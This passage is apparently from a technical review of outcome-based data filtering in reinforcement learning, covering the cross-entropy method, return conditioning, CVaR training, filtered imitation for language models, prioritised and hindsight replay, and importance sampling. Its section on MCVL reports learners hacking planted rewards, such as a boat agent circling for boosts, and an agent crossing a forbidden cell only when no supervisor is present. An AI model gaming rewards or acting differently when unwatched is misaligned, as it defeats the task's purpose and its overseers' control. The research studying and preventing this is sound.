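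Adding the constant has to be the only change to the rewards. Engineers often make rewards positive by taking exponentials, and earlier work claimed that a class of increasing transformations leaves the best policy unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample to that claim and restrict their proof to linear transformations.

### Keeping the top ten percent

It is hard to choose a threshold in advance without knowing what counts as a good return. The *cross-entropy method* sets it by rank instead. The learner tries many candidates, keeps the best few percent, refits its sampling distribution to those, and repeats. The pseudocode in *Cross-Entropy Method (CEM)*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning library skrl, applies this to episodes. It computes each episode's discounted return and keeps the states and actions from episodes at or above a chosen percentile.

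*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that when returns are noisy, this procedure maximizes a quantile of the return rather than the average. The quantile is roughly the return that the policy reaches or beats in its best few percent of runs. In the example, the gamble takes over if the engineer keeps less than the top 30% of runs and dies out if the engineer keeps more, because the gamble succeeds 30% of the time. The paper also proposes a variant, Proportional CE, that does maximize the average.

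Dambreville (2018), in *Cross-Entropy method*, measured how much keeping only the best samples lowers the average payoff. Each of 1,000 random test problems had 100 possible decisions and 100 possible states of the world, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Keeping the top 10% of samples reached 93.9% of the best achievable average, while weighting each sample by its payoff reached 99.1%. Estimating each decision's average payoff first and then keeping the top 10% of decisions reached 99%. The loss therefore comes from ranking single lucky or unlucky runs, not from ranking itself, and an engineer who can repeat each attempt can avoid it.

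Those problems had no extreme gambles. In a smaller example, Dambreville has the learner choose between a sure 1 and an even chance of +2 or −2. About a quarter of the first 100 samples return +2, more than enough to fill the top ten places, so the method settles on the gamble at once and earns an average of 0.

Luck in the starting conditions can be just as misleading. In another of Dambreville's examples, the learner starts in a good or bad situation with equal probability, then chooses between a bonus of 1 and nothing. The good situation adds 2 whatever it chooses. The top 10% of results all come from the good situation, so the learner comes to take the bonus there but keeps choosing at random in the bad one, from which no examples are kept. It averages 1.75 instead of 2. Ranking a language model's answers to different prompts on one list would cause the same problem. Answers to easy prompts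 would fill the top of the list, and the model would learn nothing about hard prompts. Comparing answers only with others to the same prompt, as GRPO does, avoids this.

### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned learning keeps every recorded run. The engineer labels each run with its return, trains a model to predict the action from the state and the label, and then gets good behaviour by supplying a high return as the label. *Decision Transformer*, which uses the same kind of network as a language model, is the best-known method of this type.

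But asking for a return of 10 amounts to imitating the runs that returned 10, so luck causes the same trouble. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate it with three actions that appear equally often in the data. One always returns 1. A second returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble, but never returns exactly 1. Among the runs that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the second. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time and averages

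$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

It could have had 1 every time. More data would only make the model reproduce those proportions more exactly.

Paster and colleagues also proved which targets such a model can reliably hit, given unlimited data. Knowing that a run hit the target must reveal nothing extra about how the environment responded to the agent's actions:

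$$P(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\ \text{target hit})$$

This is close to the earlier condition for harmless deletion, with "hit the target" in place of "kept". Returns usually don't meet the condition when the environment is random. Average returns can, and Paster and colleagues use them in their remedy, ESPER. A neural network is trained to sort the runs into clusters that help predict what the agent did but not what the environment did next. ESPER then labels each run with the average return of its cluster, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one.

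The table gives the best scores in three random environments, where 1.0 is the highest possible average. CQL is a standard method that learns Q-values from recorded data.

| Task | Conditioned on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a tile puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues built these tasks because most of the usual benchmarks, such as simulated walking robots and Atari games, are almost deterministic. In such environments, what worked before will usually work again, so good results there are weak evidence that a method can handle luck.

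### Keeping only the worst runs

Some designers instead keep only the worst episodes. In driving or surgery, the average outcome matters less than how bad the worst outcomes are, so a designer may maximize the mean of the worst 5% of returns, called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). The usual way to train for this is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst 5% and improve the policy on those.

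Keeping only the worst episodes matches the goal of improving them, but Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that it can stop the policy from learning at all, a problem they call *blindness to success*. In their example, an agent crosses a maze to a target worth 16 points and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short route passes a checkpoint where, in one episode out of five, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route has the better average return, but the long route is better for an agent meant to do well in its worst episodes. The worst 5% of a batch consists of runs that met a guard or never reached the target. Runs that took the long route did well, so the filter removes them, and the agent never learns that the long route works.

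The update can also be zero. The method uses the best return in the kept group as a kind of baseline. At one stage of training, about 90% of runs reached neither the guard nor the target and had the same low return. The worst 5% therefore had identical returns and zero advantages, as in a GRPO group whose answers are all wrong. The policy doesn't change, so the next batch looks the same. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that if 25% of runs tie for the worst return and the engineer keeps the worst 5% of each batch of 400, the chance of escaping this cycle within a million updates is below one in ten million.

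Their remedy starts by training on all the runs and gradually narrows the selection to the worst ones. Meanwhile, it keeps the emphasis on danger by making dangerous conditions more common, for example by putting the guard on duty more often, and corrects for this with importance weights. The learner then sees a lot of bad luck but still sees good decisions as well as bad ones. An agent trained this way learned to take the long route, which the standard method did not. The remedy requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but harder on a real road.

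### What goes missing with the failures

Even when filtered imitation has the right goal, using the failures could speed up learning. *Learning-Zone Energy* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) shows that if right and wrong answers have gradients of similar size and the baseline is the success rate $p$, the variance of a prompt's update is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$. On the same assumption about gradients, imitating only the right answers, which amounts to a baseline of zero, gives a variance roughly proportional to $p$. When the model is right 10% of the time, the two are nearly equal, at 0.09 and 0.10. At 90%, they are 0.09 and 0.90, so imitation needs about ten times as many samples for an equally precise update. Wrong answers are therefore most useful on prompts that the model usually gets right, because right answers there mostly confirm what it already does, while a wrong one shows what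 to avoid.

Filtering can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare one 10% of the time. Imitation would keep this three-to-one ratio with unlimited samples, but with eight samples there is a 43% chance that the rare method never appears. A model that fits the kept answers closely will then use the rare method less, which makes it even less likely to appear in the next round. Ordinary policy gradients can narrow a model's answers too, since they also reinforce whatever the model happened to sample. But imitation makes it tempting to train for many steps on one small set, which speeds up the narrowing.

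For agents that act over many steps, the most serious loss from filtering may be practice at recovering from mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an early mistake in 40 runs out of 100 and recovers in half of those, while the other 60 runs all succeed. Keeping the successes leaves 80 runs, 20 of which include a recovery. The agent can still learn how to recover, but it will also learn to make the 20 mistakes, because imitation treats every step of a kept run as an example to copy. If the engineer wants clean demonstrations and keeps only the 60 runs without mistakes, the agent has no examples of recovery to learn from.

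*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work by typing commands into a computer, describes a gap in current training data. Filters that keep only successful runs can remove the failed installations, version conflicts and abandoned repairs from which an agent could learn to diagnose a problem and back out of it. Some of the surveyed methods keep failed runs and relabel them in hindsight, or train on repaired versions. Their problems include unreliable labels and agents that learn to repeat a narrow set of repairs.

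In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained office-work agents on simulated tasks in which a simulated user can change the files or the instructions partway through. Their filter keeps runs with tool errors as long as the agent recovers and a checker verifies the result. It rejects runs with unresolved failures and runs in which the agent claims a success that the evidence doesn't support. It kept 24,732 of 77,729 runs, or 32%.

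This filter still shifted the data toward shorter runs. The longest quarter of runs had at least 19 tool-using steps before filtering and at least 16 afterwards, probably because longer runs have more chances to go wrong. In a second round of selection, Zou and colleagues compared runs only with others of similar length, to limit any further shift. They then trained the imitating models with GRPO, which can use failures as well as successes. The final models scored 4.1 to 8.7 points higher on average across six benchmarks than the models they started from, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the filter.

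### Comparisons with full reinforcement learning

Experiments disagree on how much the missing failures cost. Xiong and colleagues reported in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) that plain rejection sampling was competitive with more elaborate methods such as GRPO. Cui and colleagues found that the answer depended on the model. They trained two sizes of the same maths model, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on three sets of problems that were harder than the training set. The table gives the average share of problems solved:

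| Training data | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, right and wrong answers | 0.326 | 0.475 |
| A random 40% of prompts at each step | 0.315 | 0.467 |
| Right answers only (RAFT) | 0.330 | 0.376 |
| Prompts removed for good once all answers are right or all wrong | 0.294 | 0.425 |
| The 40% of prompts with the highest score at each step | 0.379 | 0.500 |

(For RAFT with the larger model, the paper prints an average of 0.348, but its three separate scores of 0.363, 0.575 and 0.189 average 0.376.)

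With the smaller model, imitating right answers tied with full reinforcement learning on two of the three tests and was very slightly ahead on the third, although the paper states that it did worse on every benchmark. With the larger model, it was well behind full reinforcement learning on all three. Deleting 60% of the prompts at random lowered the larger model's score by less than one percentage point, while deleting its wrong answers lowered it by about ten.

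The last row of the table comes from Cui and colleagues' own method, which also filters heavily by outcome but selects prompts rather than individual answers. Its score favours prompts that the model found hard at the start, now gets right about half the time, and is improving on. It trains on both the right and the wrong answers to the prompts it selects. An optional step stops generating answers to prompts that the model has solved completely in two consecutive passes through the data. This step retests a sample of those prompts on every pass and brings back any that the model now gets wrong, which addresses the danger of removing prompts permanently.

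Cui and colleagues attribute RAFT's poor result to a lack of exploration, but the experiment can't separate this from other explanations, such as noisier updates or a different weighting of prompts. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the same answers to any one prompt are best under both filtered imitation and GRPO, so the gap probably comes from how training proceeds rather than from a different goal. The result would then depend on the model, the number of samples and how long the engineer trains on each batch, which could explain why Xiong and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. The scores are also limited because the tests include a competition with only 30 problems, and because each score is the best the model reached at any point in training. A method that peaked early and then declined would look as good as one that stayed at its peak.

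## Replay buffers: which memories are kept and how often they return

A learner with a replay buffer selects its experience twice, first in choosing which transitions to store and for how long, and then in choosing how often to replay each one. The second choice can bias the learner as badly as the first, because replaying a transition ten times as often has the same average effect as storing ten copies of it.

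DQN keeps the last million transitions in its replay buffer and samples them uniformly, so each is replayed about eight times on average. Neither retention nor sampling depends on outcomes. Later methods made one or the other more selective, usually to speed up learning.

### Prioritised replay

Uniform sampling wastes updates on transitions the learner already predicts well. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a chain of $n$ states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode, and the only reward comes at the end of the chain. Random actions reach it with probability $2^{-n}$, so successes are rare in the buffer among many near-identical failures.

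Their method returns more often to transitions that surprise the learner. It measures surprise by the *temporal-difference error* (TD error) $\delta$, which is the bracket in the Q-learning update. Each transition $i$ then goes through four steps:

1. It enters the buffer with the highest priority so far, so that the learner is likely to replay it soon.
2. The learner samples it with probability $P(i) = p_i^\alpha / \sum_k p_k^\alpha$. The priority $p_i$ is $|\delta_i|$ plus a small constant, which stops any transition's chance from falling to zero.
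3. The learner multiplies the update by a correction weight $w_i = \big(\frac{1}{N P(i)}\big)^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer. It also divides every weight by the largest one, so that weights can only shrink an update.
4. The learner updates its estimate and records the new error as the transition's priority.

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the learner prioritises (0 means uniform sampling), and $\beta$ sets how much of the resulting distortion it corrects. If two transitions have errors of 0.8 and 0.1 and both exponents are 1, the learner replays the first eight times as often but gives each of those updates an eighth of the weight. Prioritising still helps, because many small steps disturb a neural network less than a few large ones.

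Schaul and colleagues increased the correction gradually, hypothesising that a small bias matters little while the policy and the estimates are still changing. In one version, they set $\alpha = 0.6$ and raised $\beta$ from 0.4 to 1, which is the full correction. Adding prioritised replay to DQN improved its score on 41 of 49 Atari games and raised its median score from 48% to 106%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The method is still in use, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on it for training language models.

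### Why surprising outcomes count too much

Suppose an action pays 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and then the episode ends. Its true value is 0.1. If the current estimate is $q$, a success has an error of $1-q$ and a failure has an error of size $q$. With $\alpha = 1$ and no correction, the error counts twice, since it decides both how often the learner replays the transition and how far each replay moves the estimate. The upward and downward pushes balance when

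$$0.1\,(1-q)^2 = 0.9\,q^2$$

Taking square roots gives $1-q = 3q$, so the estimate settles at $q = 0.25$. At that point, a quarter of the learner's replays of this action are successes, although only a tenth of the stored transitions are. Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias. If another action always pays 0.2, the learner will wrongly prefer the gamble.

With other exponents, the estimate settles as follows (assuming that the stored errors are up to date):

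| Prioritisation $\alpha$ | Correction $\beta$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| any | 1 | 0.10 |

This is outcome-dependent filtering, with the replay rate in place of the keep probability. It favours rare outcomes, whether good or bad. If an action gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten, its estimated value settles at 0.75 instead of 0.9. If it gives a reward of −1 a tenth of the time, the estimate settles at −0.25 instead of −0.1. An uncorrected learner therefore overvalues actions that rarely produce gains and undervalues actions that rarely produce losses.

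The bias depends on randomness in the outcomes. When the state and action fully determine what follows, a tabular learner's errors shrink to zero, leaving nothing to exaggerate. When chance is involved, the errors never go away, so the learner keeps replaying random outcomes that it can't learn to predict. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that the TD error is a poor guide in such cases, and suggest that their nearly deterministic test environments may have hidden the problem. The correction removes the bias at $\beta = 1$, as *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) also notes.

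### Replay as a change of loss function

The figure of 0.25 is also the number that minimises the average *cubed* size of the error. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, show that this is no coincidence. Training on unevenly sampled data gives the same average update as training on evenly sampled data with a different *loss function*, the formula that says how bad an error of a given size is. If the learner minimises $|\delta|^\tau$ and uses prioritised replay, it is in effect minimising

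$$|\delta|^{\,\tau + \alpha - \alpha\beta}$$

on uniform samples. The power matters because it determines which summary of the outcomes the learner ends up with. A power of 2 gives the mean, which is what a value estimate should be. A power of 1 gives the median, which for the gamble is 0. As the power rises above 2, the estimate moves towards the midpoint between the best and worst outcomes, however unlikely they are.

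With ordinary squared errors, $\tau = 2$, so the power exceeds 2 unless $\beta = 1$. Lowering $\tau$ is another way to fix this. If the learner minimises the absolute error ($\tau = 1$) with $\alpha = 1$ and no correction weights, the total is again 2. Each replay then moves the estimate by a fixed amount, so the size of the error affects only how often a memory is replayed. The estimate $q$ settles where $0.1(1-q) = 0.9q$, which gives $q = 0.1$. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, for a given average update, combining absolute errors with matching priorities also makes the updates least noisy.

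Fixed-size steps tend to overshoot when the estimate is nearly right, so LAP uses them only for larger errors. Errors below 1 get squared-error updates and uniform sampling, while larger ones get fixed-size updates and priority $|\delta|^\alpha$. PAL has the same average update as LAP but samples uniformly, so comparing the two tests whether the replay order itself helps.

On five simulated robots, LAP and PAL performed about equally well, so the benefit there came from the changed loss and not from the replay order. On the hardest task, a humanoid, the base learner scored about 6,400, ordinary prioritised replay lowered that to 5,600, and LAP and PAL reached 7,900 and 8,300. On ten Atari games the order seemed to matter, since LAP beat ordinary prioritised replay on nine and PAL lost to it on six.

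LAP's effective power for large errors is $1+\alpha$, so with $\alpha$ below 1 it is biased in the opposite direction to uncorrected prioritised replay. Suppose an action gives a reward of −100 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise, so its true value is −1. Uncorrected prioritised replay with squared errors and $\alpha = 0.5$ would estimate it at about −4.5, but LAP with the same $\alpha$ would estimate it at about −0.1. Fujimoto and colleagues defend a bias towards the median because it makes learning robust to outliers, which are often just errors in the network's own targets. That is reasonable in a video game, but less so where the outlier is the accident that the designer most wants the learner to avoid.

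### Failed attempts stored as successes

A buffer can also hold altered experience. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. An ordinary learner would get no reward and learn almost nothing, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The paper's method, HER, is for learners that take a goal as part of their input. It stores each attempt with its original goal, then stores it again with a goal that the attempt did reach and recalculates the rewards. This requires an off-policy learner because the actions were chosen for a different goal.

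In one test, the learner had to turn one string of $n$ bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with no sign of progress until the strings matched. DQN alone could solve this only up to 13 bits, but with HER it could solve it up to 50. HER remains the most common way to relabel goals, according to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026).

Relabelling selects by outcome, because the goal on each relabelled record comes from what happened after the action. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that this does no harm in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable. They also constructed a failure case, adding an action that throws the agent into a random state and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, HER records the jump as a good way to get there, so the agent learns to jump every time.

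To put numbers on this, suppose there are ten rooms and a jump lands in each with equal probability. For any requested room, a jump succeeds 10% of the time. Suppose also that four out of five replayed records carry a hindsight goal, a typical setting. All the hindsight records for a room show the jump succeeding, as do a tenth of the original ones, so the apparent success rate is

$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.1}{5} = 82\%$$

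With a discount rate of 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the learner values a perfectly reliable walk of three steps at $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so it would choose the jump instead.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this a survivorship bias and describe the result as a tendency to "run red lights". They derive the distortion exactly. Leaving out the time remaining and the goal that the policy was following, the odds of a next state $s'$ in the records for goal $g$ are

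$$P(s' \mid s,a,g) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\frac{f(g \mid s')}{f(g \mid s,a)}$$

where $f$ is the chance that hindsight will pick $g$ as the goal. This is the earlier formula for filtered transitions, with $f(g \mid s')$ as the keep probability.

The natural repair is to weight each record by the inverse of that ratio. It runs into the usual obstacle, though, because an outcome from which $g$ is unreachable has a keep probability of zero. USHER therefore draws a share $u$ of its goals at random, regardless of what happened, and uses the weight

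$$W = \frac{f(g \mid s,a)}{u\,f(g \mid s,a) + (1-u)\,f(g \mid s')}$$

In each of the ten rooms with $u = 0.5$, 55% of the recorded jumps succeed. Weighting each success by 0.18 and each failure by 2 brings the success rate back to 10%. A second network output learns the values of $f$, which are unknown in advance.

In Schramm and colleagues' tests, a simulated car trained with HER ran the red light, while one trained with USHER waited. A simulated robot throwing a ball, with wind half the time, hit its target in 75% of attempts with USHER and 55% with HER. On deterministic arm-control tasks, where HER is unbiased, the two methods did equally well. On a physical robot, USHER succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and HER in 4, but that is too few attempts to show much about which is better.

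The correction is only partial in practice. Large weights make learning noisy, so Schramm and colleagues limit them. Performance was best when the weights were kept between roughly 0.77 and 1.3. In the ten rooms, weights in that range would still make the jump look 42% reliable. USHER also needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and its proof assumes that the learner sees everything relevant about its situation.

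### What leaves the buffer

Weights can correct a replay rate afterwards, but they can't bring back a transition that has left the buffer.

DQN drops the oldest transitions from its buffer regardless of how they turned out, so the ones that remain are fair samples of what follows from each action. But the rule changes which states the buffer covers, because a learner that has become good at avoiding a danger produces fewer examples of it. Suppose a walking robot falls down the stairs once every 100,000 steps early in training. A buffer of a million transitions then holds about ten falls. Once the robot has learned to avoid the stairs and falls only once in five million steps, the buffer contains no falls about 82% of the time.

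A learner that stores its values in a table would keep its low estimate for the stairs, because nothing would overwrite it. In a neural network, training on other states can change that estimate, and the robot may drift back towards the stairs until it falls again. To guard against this kind of cycle, Schaul and colleagues suggest tracking the age of transitions and deliberately keeping enough old ones.

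Keeping only good experience is worse, because a Q-learner that never trains on an action's bad outcomes overestimates that action's value. The can-collecting robot had the same problem when its engineer deleted every run that ended in a rescue.

Keeping only the most informative experience can bias value estimates. Schaul and colleagues point out that a buffer could save memory by dropping transitions with small prediction errors, since the learner has little left to learn from them. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. When the learner's estimate is correct, at 0.1, each failure has an error of 0.1 and each success has an error of 0.9. The buffer therefore drops the failures, even though their errors are small only because the estimate already accounts for them, and the estimate climbs towards 1. Schaul and colleagues caution that erasing is "a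 more final decision" than replaying less often and may call for more emphasis on diversity.

### How much to discard

An engineer could instead try to measure directly which experience does harm. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define a sample's influence as how much the final policy's performance would have changed if training had skipped it, including the effects on later updates and on the data that later policies collect. Retraining once per sample would take far too much computation, so they estimate the influence from the gradients.

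The RINSE filter works on a PPO learner, which has no long-term buffer but can still be trained on a selection of its experience. The learner trains normally for up to five rounds. RINSE then scores every sample, discards some of those scored as harmful, rewinds the learner and retrains it on the rest. Across six control tasks, the learner needed 42.8% fewer rounds of data collection on average to match ordinary training. Scoring and retraining roughly doubled the computation per round, which cancelled out the time saved on some tasks.

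Liu and colleagues then varied the discard ratio, the share of harmful-looking experience removed, from 0 to 100%. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, every ratio they tried beat no filtering. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, moderate filtering helped, but ratios of 50% and 100% were worse than keeping everything. Ratios of 10% to 20% worked best overall.

Inaccurate scores may explain this. When Liu and colleagues removed random subsets of the data and retrained, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only about 0.2 on both tasks. That was better than the older method they compared against, but many individual scores must still be wrong. The samples with the worst scores are the most likely to be harmful, so a light filter removes mostly harmful samples, while a heavy filter also removes samples whose scores are little more than noise. Some experience is also harmful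 only in the short run. In a lunar-landing task, the team found samples that looked bad for the next update but improved the policy several rounds later.

### Letting current values decide what to learn from

RINSE evaluates experience partly by the learner's own estimates of which actions are good. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) goes further with MCVL, a method that uses the learner's current values to decide whether a new transition may enter the buffer at all. MCVL is meant to prevent reward hacking, where a learner earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

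One of their test tasks is a small grid where the agent should push a box upwards, for a reward of 1 per move. A cell at the bottom pays an unintended 5, but collecting it repeatedly means pushing the box down. The learner first trains on data that contains no hacking, from which it learns Q-values and a *reward model* that predicts the reward for each action. When it then meets the 5, the gate works as follows:

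1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If they roughly agree, the transition goes straight into the buffer. Here they don't.
2. It makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without.
3. It runs both resulting policies, in the environment or in a model of it, and scores them with the *current* reward model and Q-values, which it holds fixed.
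4. It admits the transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

The copy that learned about the 5 spends its time at the bottom of the grid, pushing the box down. The current reward model scores this behaviour low, so the gate rejects the transition. In a variant where collecting the 5 doesn't interfere with pushing the box up, the gate accepts every transition. The gate therefore responds to the predicted change in behaviour, not merely to a surprising reward.

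Opryshko and colleagues tested the gate on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a planted reward that didn't count towards the real objective. Ordinary learners pursued the planted rewards, while gated learners did about as well on the real objective as learners trained on the true reward. Simpler rules did worse in the box task. Discarding every transition with a surprising reward also threw away useful information. Keeping rejected transitions but attaching a large penalty was less reliable because the penalties built up in the buffer and stopped the copies from learning the hack, so the gate could no longer detect where it led.

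Freezing the reward model after initial training and admitting everything worked as well as the gate in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly in one where the policy could exploit the frozen model's errors. On the simulated robots, the gate made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

The guarantees depend on how accurate the current values are. Suppose the gate's score for each of the two policies is within $\epsilon$ of that policy's true return. The comparison can then be wrong by at most $2\epsilon$, which gives three results:

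- The gate rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$.
- It never rejects one that would raise the true return by more than $2\epsilon$.
- A transition that it admits lowers the true return by at most $2\epsilon$, compared with training without it.

These limits apply to one decision at a time, so they don't rule out a long series of small losses. The learner also can't check $\epsilon$, since it never observes the true return. If its values already favour the wrong behaviour, the gate won't block it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent circled to collect boosts instead of finishing the course. A reward model that had learned to value the boosts would have scored this highly. Without initial training on clean data, the gated learner hacked its reward as much as an ordinary one.

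The opposite mistake is harder to notice. In another of the grid worlds, the shortest route to the goal crosses a cell where the learner is punished only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present during initial training. When the learner later crosses the cell unsupervised and isn't punished, the gate rejects the experience because crossing is bad according to the learner's current values. The designers wanted this, since they meant the cell to be off limits at all times.

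But suppose the punishment had been a real hazard that someone had since removed. The learner would have the same values and encounter the same surprising transition, so the gate would still reject the transition. In the hot stove effect, a learner keeps a mistakenly low estimate because it stops trying the option, whereas a gated learner can try the option, find that it is safe, and discard the evidence. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting point "can entrench bad preferences". The $2\epsilon$ guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the mistaken value makes $\epsilon$ large.

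## Reweighting old experience and capping the weights

Even an unfiltered buffer holds experience from earlier policies, while the policy to be evaluated is usually the learner's current one or one that nobody has tried yet. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected by one policy (the behaviour policy) to estimate how well another (the target policy) would do. Bossens and Thomas, in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, mention medical treatment and digital marketing as typical uses, because trying a bad policy there is expensive or dangerous.

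The standard method is *importance sampling*. Prioritised replay's correction weights make up for replaying some transitions too often. Importance weights make up for a behaviour policy that took some actions too often. If $\pi$ is the target policy and $\mu$ the behaviour policy, trajectory $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}$$

Suppose the can-collecting robot searched on low battery 80% of the time and docked the other 20%, and we want to evaluate a target policy that docks 80% of the time. Each docking gets a weight of 4 and each search a weight of 0.25. Out of 100 decisions, the 20 dockings then count as 80 and the 80 searches as 20, which matches the target policy.

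With $n$ trajectories and returns $G_i$, there are two ways to average:

$$\hat V_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i G_i \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{self-normalised}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Ordinary importance sampling is correct on average, provided the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. The self-normalised version is biased in small samples. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels, so the estimate is that trajectory's return, whichever policy we meant to evaluate. The bias shrinks as data accumulate, and the estimates usually vary much less than those from the ordinary version.

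### A zero weight is a deletion

Suppose the behaviour policy picks at random between two actions at each of ten steps, and the target policy is deterministic. A trajectory that matches the target policy at every step gets a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and any other trajectory gets zero. Out of 10,000 trajectories, about 10 have a nonzero weight. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes the rest as effectively discarded.

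This drastic deletion doesn't bias the ordinary estimate. Deleting every run with a low-battery search caused a bias earlier because the remaining runs reflected a different policy from the robot's own. Importance sampling deliberately produces the same effect, and the ten remaining runs are a fair sample of what the target policy would have done.

Only about ten trajectories are expected to match, so the actual number can vary a lot by chance. If 14 match and each returned 1, the ordinary estimate is $14 \times 1{,}024 / 10{,}000 \approx 1.43$, while the self-normalised estimate is exactly 1.

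A common diagnostic is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals $n$ when all the weights are equal, and 10 when ten trajectories share all the weight. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) interprets it as the number of full-information examples that the data can supply. It can be tiny in practice, as in a test on medical records by Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, where 500 trajectories had an effective sample size of 1.9.

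Each extra step in the example halves the number of survivors, and in general the variance can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. There are several ways to make the data go further:

- *Per-decision* importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions that came before it. About 5,000 of the 10,000 trajectories then help to estimate the first reward and 2,500 the second, though still only ten the last.
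- Bossens and Thomas leave out the ratios for states where the choice of action hardly matters. In a small world where a lift carries the agent part of the way, this cut the mean squared error from 0.30 to 0.003 in the largest version tested.
- Analysts often soften the target policy so that it sometimes takes other actions, as *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. If the target in the example deviates 10% of the time, the effective sample size rises from about 10 to about 71. But the estimate is now for a policy that makes all ten intended choices only 35% of the time.

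### When the estimate never settles

The usual convergence proofs assume a fixed behaviour policy. But the policy changes from one episode to the next if, for example, an agent obeys its operator more and more often. Stuart Armstrong proves in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* that both kinds of estimate can then fail to converge, even if every possible history occurs infinitely often.

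In the counterexample, the agent reaches a state where action $a$ earns −1 and action $b$ earns −3, and then the episode ends. The target policy picks each action half the time, so the state's true value is −2. In episode $n$, the agent follows the target policy with probability $1/(n \log n)$ and otherwise takes $b$, so it takes $a$ with probability $1/(2n\log n)$. These probabilities shrink, but their sum is infinite, so the agent takes $a$ infinitely often.

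When the agent takes $a$, the weight is $n \log n$. The weight for $b$ is about 1/2. The expected weighted return is exactly −2 in every episode, but the running estimate can be far from it. Between the tenth episode and the millionth, the agent takes $a$ only about 0.9 times on average. Until it does, the ordinary estimate is near −1.5 and the self-normalised one is −3. If the agent first takes $a$ in the millionth episode, the weight is about 13.8 million. The ordinary estimate falls to about −15.3 and the self-normalised one rises to about −1.07. Further episodes with $b$ slowly move both back toward their earlier values, until the agent takes $a$ again, with an even larger weight.

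The effective sample size measures how unevenly the weights are spread over the existing data, so it doesn't reflect important histories that haven't happened yet. Before $a$ appears, all the weights are nearly equal, so the formula returns almost the full number of episodes.

Armstrong also gives a sufficient condition for convergence. The target policy must itself have some chance of reaching every state and action, and the agent's chance of following it in each state may fall to zero only more slowly than any power of $1/n$. (Formally, after some point this chance must never rise, and it must stay above $e^{-(1-\delta)\sqrt{\log n}}$ for some positive $\delta$.) A chance of $1/\log n$ meets this condition and is similar to the schedule for obeying interruptions described earlier.

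An estimate that converges in the limit can still have a large error at any given time. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each lap of a loop, and the action that continues the loop works with probability 0.9. If the target policy always takes that action and the behaviour policy takes it at most 90% of the time, a single weighted return has infinite variance.

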